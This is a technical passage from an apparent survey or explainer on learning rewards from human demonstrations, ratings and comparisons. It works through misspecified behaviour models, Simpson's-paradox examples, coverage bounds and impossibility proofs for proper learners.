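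*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behaviour can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, for example, if people choose one option 99% of the time, the inferred reward difference is 4.6, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. A change of less than one percentage point in behaviour thus raises the inferred difference by half.

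In the same paper's experiments, however, the reward error fell consistently across several human biases and environments as the assumed model came closer to real behaviour. This is compatible with the proof, which concerns the worst case. Improving the behaviour model is therefore worthwhile, although it isn't guaranteed to reduce the error in general.

### Detecting that no hypothesis fits

A learner could also check whether even its best candidate explains the person well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) built such a check for a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their learner scores each path x of the arm by a cost θ·Φ(x), where Φ(x) lists the path's features and θ gives their weights. Cost is reward with the sign reversed. The behaviour model is

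P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x)).

A person with β = 0 moves at random, and one with a very large β demonstrates almost perfectly. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ. They hold the overall size of θ constant, because doubling θ and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged. If some θ explains the demonstration, a high β fits well with it. If none does, the best β is near zero for every θ, and the robot can ask for clarification or disregard the input.

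Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide the arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The learner had three features: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. When the task was to avoid the laptop, the learner inferred the right θ and a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, a distance none of the features measured, β was low for every θ.

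The check failed when a missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop. From one of these paths, the learner concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop, and pooling all twelve demonstrations lowered the learner's confidence, but it still favoured laptop avoidance as the explanation.

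The reverse error also occurred. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but the learner's formula favoured dropping it at once and then moving it just above the surface. Single demonstrations therefore looked poorly explained even though the learner had the right feature, and only the pooled data clearly identified that feature. A low β can thus mean that the person and the designer have different ideas of a good demonstration, rather than that a feature is missing.

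Bobu and colleagues also developed a faster version for people who push the arm to correct it as it moves. It compares the person's push u with the smallest push u° that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u°‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring a cup nearer the table, so β̂ is high. A mostly sideways push that happens to lower the cup gives a low β̂, which suggests that the person wanted something else. The robot then changes its weights only to the extent that a known feature probably explains the push.

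Twelve participants corrected either the height of the cup or its tilt, and the robot's reward class included the relevant feature in half the tasks. When the feature was missing, the new method ended with significantly lower regret than one that treated every push as reliable evidence about the reward, but the two did not differ significantly when the feature was included. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected, since the method prevents false updates but cannot supply the missing feature.

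The evidence comes from small studies with one kind of robot and a few features. Bobu and colleagues add that a richer class makes it harder to detect that no reward in the class is right, because some reward in it can explain almost any single input. The robot may need many varied inputs to get a set that no single reward can explain.

The length example shows how hard it can be to detect a misspecified reward. The fitted reward predicts that the longer answer will win 73% of the time, and it does. If each pair gets only one judgment and the learner records only lengths and outcomes, no amount of data will show a misfit. Several judgments of the same pair would reveal it, because the longer answer would win 88% of the time in some pairs and 12% in others, whereas the fitted reward predicts 73% in all of them.

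### When comparing answers to the same prompt removes the error

A learner can avoid the error if its class leaves out only a term that depends on the prompt alone, as when raters give higher marks to every response to an easy prompt. As with the post-box ratings, the term distorts the result if the learner fits the ratings themselves, but it cancels if the learner fits the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt.

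Lee and colleagues construct a case in which regression on ratings chooses the wrong answer with growing certainty. In the version below, the labels are invented and ratings run from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the rating and, in brackets, the share of the data:

| | Careful answer | Quick answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 0.875 (12.5%) | 0.75 (37.5%) |
| Hard prompt | 0.125 (37.5%) | 0 (12.5%) |
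| Average rating | 0.3125 | 0.5625 |

The careful answer is better by 0.125 on both prompts, but its average rating is lower because it appears mostly on the hard prompt, where ratings are lower. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. The learner's class contains two rewards, neither of which depends on the prompt. The first assigns 0.125 to the careful answer and 0 to the quick answer, which is the correct difference. The second assigns each answer its average rating. Regression on ratings selects the second because its mean squared error is lower (0.105 against 0.281), and the system then always gives the quick answer.

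With n prompts in the data, the probability of this mistake is at least 1 − exp(−25n/288), which is 99.98% for a hundred prompts. If each prompt has at least two rated answers, regression on differences finds the right reward with probability at least 1 − (5/8)^n, or about 99% for ten prompts.

The general bounds show the same contrast. Let |R| be the number of rewards in the class, M the largest value any of them takes, U the largest possible rating and σ² the variance of the noise in the ratings. There are n prompts and N ratings in total. The *approximation error* ε is the mean squared difference between the true reward and the closest member of the class. Leaving out constant factors in the statistical terms, Lee and colleagues bound the mean squared error in the learned rewards, after removing each prompt's average, as follows with probability 1 − δ:

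- Regression on ratings: 2ε + [(M² + MU)/n + σ²/N] · log(|R|/δ)
- Regression on differences: [M²/n + (σ² + MU)/N] · log(|R|/δ)

As the data grow, the bound for ratings falls only to 2ε, while the bound for differences falls to zero. Differences also help when ratings are large, because the term MU shrinks as the total number of ratings grows, instead of the number of prompts.

Ratings keep an advantage when few comparisons are informative. Lee and colleagues simulated rewards linear in their features, using data that seldom included both a good and a bad action in the same situation. Without a term that depended only on the situation, regression on ratings had lower regret than learning from differences in every instance they ran. When they made that term large enough, learning from differences had lower regret.

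Lee and colleagues also tried both methods on answers from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained linear reward models on 800 prompts and used them to select answers to 200 others. With 64 or more rated answers per training prompt, differences gave significantly lower regret. With 512, regret was 10% to 24% lower, depending on the source of the ratings. The ratings came from three existing reward models rather than from people, so the experiment compares the fitting methods but gives little evidence about human raters. Lee and colleagues leave open whether real rewards for language models differ from the learner's class only by a term that depends on the prompt alone.

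### How a small average error becomes a large loss

Differencing doesn't help if the missing part of the reward depends on the answer. In the length example, the missing part is correctness, which depends on the answer, and the Bradley–Terry fit already uses only differences. The damage then depends on how often the data include the answers that the system might choose.

Lee and colleagues measure this by *coverage*. Let π(y | x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x in the data. Each prompt's value is 1/π(y | x) for the rarest answer that some reward in the class ranks first. The coverage coefficient C is the average of these values over prompts, so a higher C means worse coverage. If the data for every prompt are split equally among ten answers, and each is ranked first by some reward in the class, C is 10. If the rarest top-ranked answer makes up 1% of the data for every prompt, C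 is 100.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the learned reward is off by 0.1 on this rare answer and correct on everything else. The mean squared error is only 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. But if a system always gives the rare answer, the learned reward is off by 0.1 every time, which equals √(C × 0.0001).

No learner can avoid this dependence in general. Lee and colleagues drop the assumption that only a prompt-only term is missing, and prove that for every learner there is a problem with coverage C and approximation error ε in which its expected regret is at least

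(1/48) · (√(Cε) + U · √(C log₂|R| / N)).

Regret here means the shortfall from making the best decision in every situation, so unlike excess risk, it includes the loss due to the limits of the class. Only the second term shrinks as the number of ratings N grows. The result covers improper learners as well as proper ones. With ε = 0.0001 and C = 100, the first term is of order 0.1, although the factor of 1/48 reduces the guaranteed loss to about 0.002. The result is useful for showing how the first term scales, since a hundredfold increase in C makes it ten times larger for the same ε.

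Lee and colleagues say that they used generative AI tools to help formulate and prove their results, and that at least two authors checked every proof the tools produced.

Their bound uses the average squared error, which can be small even when errors about rare answers are large. In the problems they construct, the largest single error is √(2Cε), so the first term is of the same order as that error. A learner with a good bound on its largest error may therefore do much better than one would expect from C.

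They also stress that this is a worst case for a finite amount of data. The number of situations in their construction grows with N, so the learner never has enough data on each one. With a million ratings, ε = 0.0001 and C = 100, the reward class is wrong about one rare answer in each of 4,300 situations. The data contain about 5,000 ratings of those answers, just over one per answer. If the set of situations stayed fixed as N grew, an improper learner could estimate the reward of every answer separately, and its regret would fall towards zero.

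## Why can no learner find the best model from demonstrations alone?

Unlike an improper learner that keeps collecting ratings, a proper learner that sees only demonstrations may never find the best model in its class, even with unlimited data on just two situations. Demonstrations leave the reward gaps unknown, which doesn't matter if the class contains the perfect rule. But if every model in the class makes mistakes somewhere, the learner must choose which mistakes to accept without knowing how much reward each one loses.

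### Choosing which mistakes to accept

Bhatia and colleagues study a learner that receives a random sample of situations, gets information about them from people, and must then choose a model from its class F. They judge the chosen model by its excess risk under the true reward u\* and assume no particular structure for u\*. In their illustrative figure, the situations fall into three clusters, and no model in F decides correctly in all three.

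In the following version, which uses invented numbers, the clusters lie along a line. A model cuts the line at any one point and gives decision 1 on one side and decision 0 on the other.

| Cluster | Share of situations | Right decision | Reward gap | Average loss from erring here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 45% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Middle | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Right | 45% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

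A perfect rule needs two cuts. A model with one cut can be right in any two clusters but must err in the third. The best model errs in the left cluster, where mistakes are frequent but each one loses little reward. A learner that maximizes agreement with the expert instead errs in the small middle cluster, which gives it an excess risk of 0.055. If the left and right gaps were swapped, the best model would err in the right cluster, but the expert's demonstrations would stay the same.

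### Two situations with identical demonstrations

Bhatia and colleagues state that learning from demonstrations alone can leave a loss that doesn't shrink with more data, but they don't give this claim its own theorem. Two situations are enough to prove it, with an argument similar to one they use for a related lower bound.

Let the situations a and b be equally likely, and let decision 1 be right in both. The model class contains two models. Model f_a decides 1 in a and 0 in b, so it is right only in a. Model f_b does the reverse. The true reward is one of two possibilities, where d is a number between 0 and 1:

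| Reward gaps in (a, b) | Average loss of f_a | Average loss of f_b | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, d) | d/2 | 1/2 | f_a |
| (d, 1) | 1/2 | d/2 | f_b |

Choosing the wrong model gives an excess risk of 1/2 − d/2 = (1 − d)/2 in either case. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The expert decides 1 in both situations under either reward. Any sequence of demonstrations is therefore equally probable under the two rewards.
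2. Let p be the probability that the learner outputs f_a, taking into account both the random sample and any coin flips the learner makes. Since the learner sees nothing but demonstrations, p is the same under both rewards.
3. With gaps (1, d), the learner errs by choosing f_b, so its expected excess risk is (1 − p)(1 − d)/2. With gaps (d, 1), it errs by choosing f_a, and its expected excess risk is p(1 − d)/2.
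4. These two numbers add up to (1 − d)/2 for every p, so the larger one is at least (1 − d)/4.

This argument does not depend on the number of demonstrations. The bound would hold even if the learner knew the right decision in every situation and how often each situation occurs. The bound approaches 1/4 as d approaches 0. The proof uses a small positive gap because at d = 0 the expert would have no reason to prefer either decision in one of the situations.

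The car that responds only to red objects is an example of this problem with d = 0.1, where "brake for red" is f_a and "ignore red" is f_b. Suppose the designers can't rule out a reward with the gaps reversed, perhaps because heavy traffic makes sudden braking at a post box very dangerous while the stop signs are on empty side roads. A learner that always picks the same model might then have an excess risk of 0.45, whichever model it picks. A learner that flips a coin has an expected excess risk of 0.225 under both rewards, which is the best possible guarantee.

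Every learner's excess risk, averaged over the two rewards, is exactly (1 − d)/4, so no method does better on one without doing worse on the other. The worst-case bound therefore doesn't rest on a single strange reward that a sensible learner would rarely meet. Prior knowledge can help. If the designers are 90% sure that the gaps are (1, 0.1), choosing f_a has an expected excess risk of only 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. But demonstrations will never change how sure they are.

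A loss of 1/4 is also the most that any problem with two decisions and a finite model class can force on a learner with unlimited demonstrations. The worst reward has a gap close to 0 wherever the best model errs and a gap of 1 elsewhere, so the learner loses only where its own model is wrong and the best one is right. Suppose the best model is drawn at random from a known mixture, and the learner draws its own model independently from the same mixture. Where a share t of the mixture errs, the learner's model is wrong and the best one is right with probability t(1 − t), which is at most 1/4. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner can therefore draw its model from a single mixture that keeps its expected excess risk at or below 1/4, whichever model is best.

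### When not knowing the reward costs nothing

Bhatia and colleagues also prove a two-part upper bound on the excess risk. One part is a generalization term, which reflects the difference between the sample and the full range of situations. The other comes from errors in the estimated rewards, multiplied by how often the best model errs on the sample.

A version for two decisions shows where the parts come from. Let g(x) be the reward gap in situation x, between 0 and 1, and let L(f) be the average reward that model f loses through its mistakes. The learner has n sampled situations, knows the right decision in each, and has an estimate of each gap. Suppose no estimate is too low and none is more than η too high. (If the estimates can be off by up to η/2 in either direction, adding η/2 to all of them achieves this.) The learner outputs the model f̂ with the smallest estimated loss on the sample.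 The excess risk of f̂ is L(f̂) − L(f\*), where f\* is the best model in the class.

Let L̂(f) be the average loss on the sample with the true gaps and L̃(f) the same average with the estimated gaps. Let e be the share of sampled situations in which f\* errs. Then

L̂(f̂) ≤ L̃(f̂) ≤ L̃(f\*) ≤ L̂(f\*) + ηe.

The first inequality holds because no estimate is too low, and the second because f̂ has the smallest estimated loss. The last holds because an overestimated gap adds to the loss of f\* only where f\* errs, and then by at most η. If G is the largest difference between L(f) and L̂(f) for any model in the class, moving from the sample to all situations adds at most G for each of the two models:

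excess risk ≤ 2G + ηe.

A learner with only demonstrations can treat every gap as 1, which makes η at most 1. It then picks the model that disagrees with the expert least often, as in ordinary classification. If the model class contains the perfect rule, e is zero, so the second term is zero however poor the gap estimates are. With a thousand models and ten thousand demonstrations, any model that agrees with every demonstration errs in at most 0.1% of new situations, with 95% confidence. Its excess risk is then at most 0.001, even though the learner has no information about the gaps.

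In the two-situation problem, f\* is wrong half the time and the true gaps are at least d, so treating every gap as 1 gives η = 1 − d. The second term is then (1 − d)/2, which is exactly what a learner loses by choosing the wrong model, so a better analysis could not remove this term in general.

Between these extremes, the loss grows as the models fit the expert less well. For a learner that treats every gap as 1, e in the bound can be replaced with the share of demonstrations that f̂ gets wrong, because each mistake lowers the reward by at most 1. Designers can measure this share. If the closest model disagrees with the expert in 2% of cases, not knowing the true reward lowers the reward earned by at most 0.02, apart from the generalization term.

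Whether an average loss of 0.02 is small depends on the scale, where 1 is the loss from the worst possible mistake. If that mistake is missing a stop sign, and it is a thousand times worse than a needless stop, then an average loss of 0.02 per roadside object is as bad as twenty needless stops at every object.

### Why the sampled situations are enough

Because u\* may be any function, its values in the sampled situations need not reveal anything about its values elsewhere. Bhatia and colleagues show that a learner can still choose a good model, because it needs to estimate the rewards only in the situations it has sampled.

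The learner has to compare models by their average loss, which it can estimate without predicting each case. A pollster can similarly estimate a candidate's share of the vote without knowing how any particular person outside the sample will vote. For a fixed model, the loss in a random situation is between 0 and 1, and the average of n such losses is close to its expected value, however irregularly the reward varies between situations.

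The learner must also avoid picking a model that looks good only by luck. This risk depends on the size of the model class and not on the complexity of the reward. For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives with probability 1 − δ

G ≤ √(ln(2|F|/δ) / (2n)).

With a thousand models, ten thousand situations and 95% confidence, 2G is at most 0.046. If the learner knows the gaps in those situations exactly, its excess risk is also at most 0.046, even when every model in the class makes many mistakes.

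The same kind of bound can hold for infinite model classes. Two models that make the same decisions in all the sampled situations have the same average loss on the sample under every possible reward. The bound therefore depends on how many different patterns of decisions the class can produce on the sample. For example, the class of models that cut a line once is infinite, but it can produce at most 2n of the 2^n conceivable patterns on n points, so the bound applies to it.

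The learner still needs to know the gaps in the sampled situations, and an expert's perfect decisions don't reveal them. Bhatia and colleagues learn them by asking questions that compare decisions across several situations at once.

### What the impossibility requires

The proof relies on three conditions: the learner is proper, the expert always makes the best decision, and the reward is unrestricted.

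If the learner could output any rule, it could decide 1 in both situations, as the expert does, and lose nothing under either reward. But being able to output any rule isn't always enough. In Hanneke and colleagues' three-answer class, the same demonstrations can fit rewards that require different answers, so even a learner that may output any rule can be wrong about a third of the time.

Letting the system give two answers would also remove the loss in this example. In each situation, one of the two models makes the right decision, 1, so a system that returned both decisions would always include it. This wouldn't work for a car, which can't both brake and drive on, but developers often let a system propose several programs or proofs and judge it by the best one. Chakraborty and Ma prove a related benefit for learners that may output any policy. To come within ε of an arbitrary, possibly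 imperfect demonstrator, a learner that gives one answer can need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, but one that gives two needs only on the order of 1/ε, because it can include both likely candidates without estimating which is better.

The expert's perfection matters because a perfect expert never has to choose which mistake to make. Suppose the expert, like the learner, could use only f_a or f_b. The expert would use f_a with gaps (1, d) and f_b with gaps (d, 1), so a single demonstration would identify the best model. An expert who errs at random can also reveal something about the gaps if they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

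### When the reward belongs to a small known class

The remaining condition, that the reward is unrestricted, can be weakened. The proof uses only two rewards, so the bound of (1 − d)/4 holds for any reward class that contains both, even if the learner knows the true reward is one of the two.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee that Joshi and colleagues prove for finite reward classes, because their learner may output any policy. Both rewards rank decision 1 first everywhere, so their learner can decide perfectly here without any data. The proper learner is limited to its models, which don't include the perfect rule.

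The same argument tells us which reward classes cause trouble. Take two rewards r and r′ in the class that rank the same decision first in every situation, and write err_r(f) for the excess risk of model f when r is the true reward. Every learner then has, under at least one of the two rewards, an expected excess risk of at least

½ · min_{f ∈ F} [err_r(f) + err_r′(f)].

For a finite model class, this is zero if some model is best under both rewards, and positive otherwise. For example, it is zero for the gaps (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.9), because f_a is best under both. It is also zero for a class in which all gaps are equal, because the best model is then the one with the fewest mistakes.

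Many natural reward classes contain a pair of rewards that demonstrations cannot distinguish. For example, a driving reward might subtract one weight for each missed stop sign and another for each needless stop. This class has only two parameters, but they can produce the gaps (1, 0.1) or (0.1, 1). A perfect driver makes neither mistake, so the demonstrations show only that both weights are positive.

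*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies the case where the reward class is known but the expert's policy may lie outside the learner's policy class. The usual assumption is that the learner's class contains the expert's policy, which the paper calls impractical. The paper seeks a policy that performs well under any reward in the reward class. In the two-situation problem, a learner with that aim can do no better than flip a coin between f_a and f_b.

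### Decisions under uncertainty

Demonstrations can reveal the weights if the expert sometimes has to decide without knowing the facts. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse an expert who makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The loss is c for acting when it isn't needed and 1 − c for failing to act when it is, where c is between 0 and 1.

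Let q be the probability, given what the expert can see, that action is needed. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − q)c, and not acting has an expected loss of q(1 − c). The second minus the first is q − c, so the expert acts whenever q is at least c, and the reward gap is |q − c|. A learner with access to q can therefore compute the gap in every situation once it finds c.

In the driving case, suppose one driver considers a missed stop sign ten times as bad as a needless stop, so that c = 1/11. When fog hides the shape of a red object, this driver should brake if there is at least a 9% chance that it is a stop sign. A second driver, who considers a needless stop ten times as bad as a missed sign, has c = 10/11 and should brake only when at least 91% sure. In clear weather q is always 0 or 1, so the two drivers behave identically.

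Laidlaw and Russell prove that if q is never strictly between 0 and 1, no algorithm can reliably estimate c from any number of decisions. With uncertainty, the learner can find c to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, from

ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common situations with q close to c are. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only 2% of situations are uncertain and the rest are clear, the number rises to about 3,700. Either estimate would show that "brake for red" is the better of the two models when c is 1/11 and the two kinds of object are equally common.

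This works because one number determines all the gaps. Laidlaw and Russell also let c depend on an attribute, such as whether a patient has insurance, and estimate it separately for each group, which requires decisions close to the threshold in every group. If every situation had its own c, a decision would show only whether that c was above or below q, and the size of the gap would again be unknown.

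The result also assumes that the learner knows q in every situation and that the expert minimizes expected cost. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that real people may not minimize expected cost, and they also consider an expert who chooses the best rule from a restricted class. For example, a doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows the class, and raising c only switches the best rule's decisions from acting to not acting, a formula of the same form gives the number of decisions needed. If the learner doesn't know the class, the bound grows with 1/ε² and requires a further technical condition. If the learner knows only that the expert's excess risk is small, it can't identify c, even with unlimited data.

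## Do pairwise comparisons escape the limit?

Pairwise comparisons escape the limit only if people sometimes answer wrongly and the learner knows how their mistakes depend on the reward gap between the two decisions. Answers from a person who never errs rank the decisions in each situation, but they give a proper learner no more information about the size of the gaps than demonstrations do.

### What error-free comparisons add

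As before, decision 1 is right in both situations, a and b, and the learner must choose between f_a, which errs in b, and f_b, which errs in a. Now the learner can also ask an infallible person which decision is better in either situation, as often as it likes. The answer is always decision 1, whether the gaps are (1, d) or (d, 1). The learner's data are therefore the same under both rewards, and the rest of the proof applies unchanged. The expected excess risk is still at least (1 − d)/4 under one of them.

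With only two possible decisions, an error-free comparison contains the same information as a perfect demonstration. With three or more, comparisons also rank the wrong decisions. Suppose a car can brake, slow down or drive on. A demonstration at a stop sign shows that braking is best, while comparisons also show that slowing down is better than driving on. If one model slows down at stop signs, another drives on, and the two agree everywhere else, only comparisons identify the better model.

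Comparisons stop helping in this way when each model makes better decisions than the other in some situations. Error-free comparisons prove that f is at least as good as f′ only if f makes an equally good or better decision in every situation that occurs. If f′ makes the better decision in even one kind of situation, some reward with the same rankings favours f′. In that kind of situation, this reward gives a value near 1 to the decision of f′ and everything ranked above it, and a value near 0 to the rest. In all other situations, it gives all decisions almost equal values.

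Bhatia and colleagues illustrate the same limit with road signs. Comparisons can teach a learner that mistaking a stop sign for a post box is worse than mistaking it for a red signal, but not whether to classify the stop sign or the post box correctly when no model in its class can do both. Their remedy is the k-comparison, a question that covers several situations at once.

### How mistakes reveal the gaps

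Real people do err, and they tend to err more often when two options are close in value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, gaps of 1 and 0.1 give 73.1% and 52.5% right answers. A learner that sees many answers to the same question can estimate the rate p of right answers and solve for the gap:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p)).

To choose between f_a and f_b, the learner only needs to know which gap is larger. Suppose it has n independent answers about each situation, and the two rates differ by Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the learner ranks the gaps wrongly from these answers is at most exp(−nΔ²). Here Δ is 0.206, so 71 answers about each situation are enough for 95% confidence. If the person never made mistakes, even a million answers would not show which gap is larger.

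The same method works with more than two decisions. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that enough repeated comparisons by one person would reveal all of that person's rewards up to an added constant, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from another.

Demonstrations can also reveal gaps if the expert's noise has a suitable form. Bobu and colleagues use a behaviour model called *Boltzmann rationality*, in which an expert takes decision y with probability proportional to exp(β u\*(x, y)), where β measures consistency. With two decisions and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the same calculation reveals the gaps.

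A general version of this result covers experts who make sequences of decisions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that a learner with a correct Boltzmann model eventually finds a reward that ranks all policies correctly, which is enough to find the best member of any model class. Data from an optimal expert don't guarantee a correct ranking, except in the trivial case of one situation with two decisions, where there is only one gap between decisions.

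The cost of learning from mistakes rises as people become more reliable. With consistency β, the chance of a right answer is

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)).

If β is 20, a person errs about once in 22,000 answers when the gap is 0.5, and about once in 485 million when it is 1. A learner would need tens of thousands of answers to the same question to see even the more common mistake. As β grows without limit, the error rate falls to zero and the answers stop providing information about the size of the gaps.

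### Only the product of gap and consistency is visible

In the formula above, β and the gap appear only as a product. A gap of 1 with β = 1 produces 73.1% right answers, and so does a gap of 0.5 with β = 2. The ambiguity is harmless if β is the same in every situation, because the learned reward is then a rescaled copy of the true one.

It does matter if consistency varies between situations. People may answer more reliably about things they know well, or about pairs that are easy to tell apart. The two-situation problem then returns in full:

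| Gaps in (a, b) | Consistency in (a, b) | Right answers in (a, b) | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1) | (1, 10) | 73.1%, 73.1% | f_a |
| (0.1, 1) | (10, 1) | 73.1%, 73.1% | f_b |

The answers have the same distribution in both rows, so a learner that considers both rows possible has an expected excess risk of at least 0.225 in one of them, even with unlimited noisy answers. Bhatia and colleagues' framework allows for this by letting each question have its own error rate, anywhere below one half, so noise alone gives no information about the gaps.

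A learner can infer more from comparisons if it can rule out differences in consistency as large as tenfold. Suppose the designers know that consistency, β, varies by at most a factor of ρ between situations. If the log-odds of a right answer in a are more than ρ times the log-odds in b, the gap in a must be larger. With true gaps of 1 and 0.1 and equal consistency, the ratio of log-odds is 10, so the conclusion holds for any ρ below 10. With gaps of 1 and 0.5, it holds only for ρ below 2. Comparisons can therefore separate very unequal mistakes under a fairly loose behaviour model, but they need a much stricter one to separate similar mistakes.

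The shape of the formula also affects the inferred rewards. A person might follow Bradley–Terry with β = 1 but lose attention on 2% of questions and answer those at random. For true gaps of 4.6 and 9.2, this person is right about 98.0% and 99.0% of the time. A learner that ignores the lapses infers gaps of 3.9 and 4.6, so a mistake that is twice as bad looks only about 17% worse. Lapses distort large gaps the most, and those gaps correspond to the mistakes a designer most wants to avoid.

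### How accurate must the behaviour model be?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for demonstrations. The learner fits the reward's parameters θ by maximum likelihood, and the reward error is the squared distance between the fitted θ and the true θ. The error in the behaviour model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

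The proof that a tiny model error can cause a large reward error relies on a contrived example. Actions and θ both range from 0 to 1, and a high θ rewards high actions while a low θ rewards low ones. The learner sees one action, equal to 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But θ is actually close to 0, and the person hugely overvalues a sliver of actions around 1. This makes the observed action the person's most likely one, even though the sliver is so narrow that the person seldom acts inside it. Narrowing the sliver brings the divergence between the model and the person's behavior as close to zero as desired, while the reward error remains nearly as large as the full range of θ.

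Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the bias falls on exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. They then give a condition that limits the damage, called *strong log-concavity*. It requires the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, to curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising θ further must not make it attractive again. The bound is then

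expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where the average is over the situations that the person visits.

With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. Let L(θ) be the average negative log-likelihood of the person's actions under the learner's model. The learner's estimate θ̂ minimizes L, and L has curvature at least c, so L(θ\*) − L(θ̂) is at least (c/2)(θ̂ − θ\*)², where θ\* is the true parameter. This difference also equals the divergence between the person and the model at θ\* minus the divergence at θ̂. Divergences are never negative, so the difference is at most the divergence at θ\*. Therefore (c/2)(θ̂ − θ\*)² is also at most the divergence at θ\*, and rearranging gives the bound.

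How useful the guarantee is depends on c. For a single reward difference under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, c equals P(1 − P), where P is the preference rate at the largest difference the learner considers. If differences go up to 1, the factor 2/c is about 10. If they go up to 4.6, where people choose correctly 99% of the time, it is about 200, and at 99.9% it is about 2,000. The guarantee is weakest where people rarely err, and mistakes there also contain the least information about the size of the reward difference.

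Some reasonable behaviour also violates the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which moving up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Raising θ therefore makes the move less attractive and then attractive again.

They also bound the divergence for two common biases: false beliefs about the effects of actions, and *myopia*, which means giving too little weight to later rewards. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants can be very large. Their gridworlds have five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, meaning that a reward one step later counts 98% as much. With those values, the bound for false beliefs is 100,000 times the error in the person's beliefs, which is too loose to be of much use for any realistic bias.

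The experiments are more encouraging than the constants. In three 8 × 4 gridworlds, a simulated person tried to reach a goal worth 3 while avoiding lava, with a waypoint worth 1 as a safer alternative. Each move had a 30% chance of going in another direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4, assuming the person was noisily optimal. Hong and colleagues made the simulated person either underestimate the chance of a stray move or plan myopically. The reward error grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

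Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game. Ten real people also played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these people's pooled games, then moved the learner's behaviour model in steps from near-optimal play towards this policy. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model moved closer to the policy.

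These results show that improving a behaviour model in the right direction helps when a single number is unknown. But the experiment used the imitation of the real players as its target, so it doesn't show how a designer would know the right direction.

### Which errors are harmless?

A learner free to use any rule needs a reward under which the right policies are optimal. For a proper learner to be safe for every model class, the reward must put all policies in the right order. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) characterises which errors in the behaviour model are harmless under each of these standards.

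Under the first standard, a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model finds the right policies as long as the real person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. Under the second standard, the model tolerates only a wrong value for the overall consistency β. The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no errors under either standard.

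The car that responds only to red objects shows the difference. Suppose a driver makes the right decision at 60% of stop signs and 90% of post boxes, perhaps because the post boxes are on a familiar route. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that the car should brake at stop signs and drive on at post boxes, but it infers reward gaps of 0.41 and 2.20 when the true gaps are 1 and 0.1. A learner that can distinguish the two objects still acts correctly at both, but this car has to treat them the same way, so it will drive on at both, with an excess risk of 0.45.

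Skalse and Abate also prove that the usual models can fail both standards if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong idea of what actions lead to. To see why the discount factor matters, suppose we give each state s a bonus Φ(s) and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. For a person with discount factor γ, these additions add up to a constant that depends only on the starting state, so the person's behaviour doesn't reveal them. A learner that evaluates plans with a slightly different discount factor γ′ is left with an extra (γ − γ′)Φ(next state) at each step. If the factors differ by 0.001 and the bonuses are as large as 10,000, this extra term can reach 10 per step, enough to outweigh ordinary rewards of about 1.

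Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how wrong the order of policies can become. Their measure ignores differences between rewards that don't affect the order, including overall scale, and gives 0 for identical orders and 1 for opposite ones. They prove that if the assumed discount factor or effects of actions are even slightly wrong, no error below 0.5 can be guaranteed. For any behaviour model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with the reward, no error below 1 can be guaranteed if the observed behaviour changes slightly.

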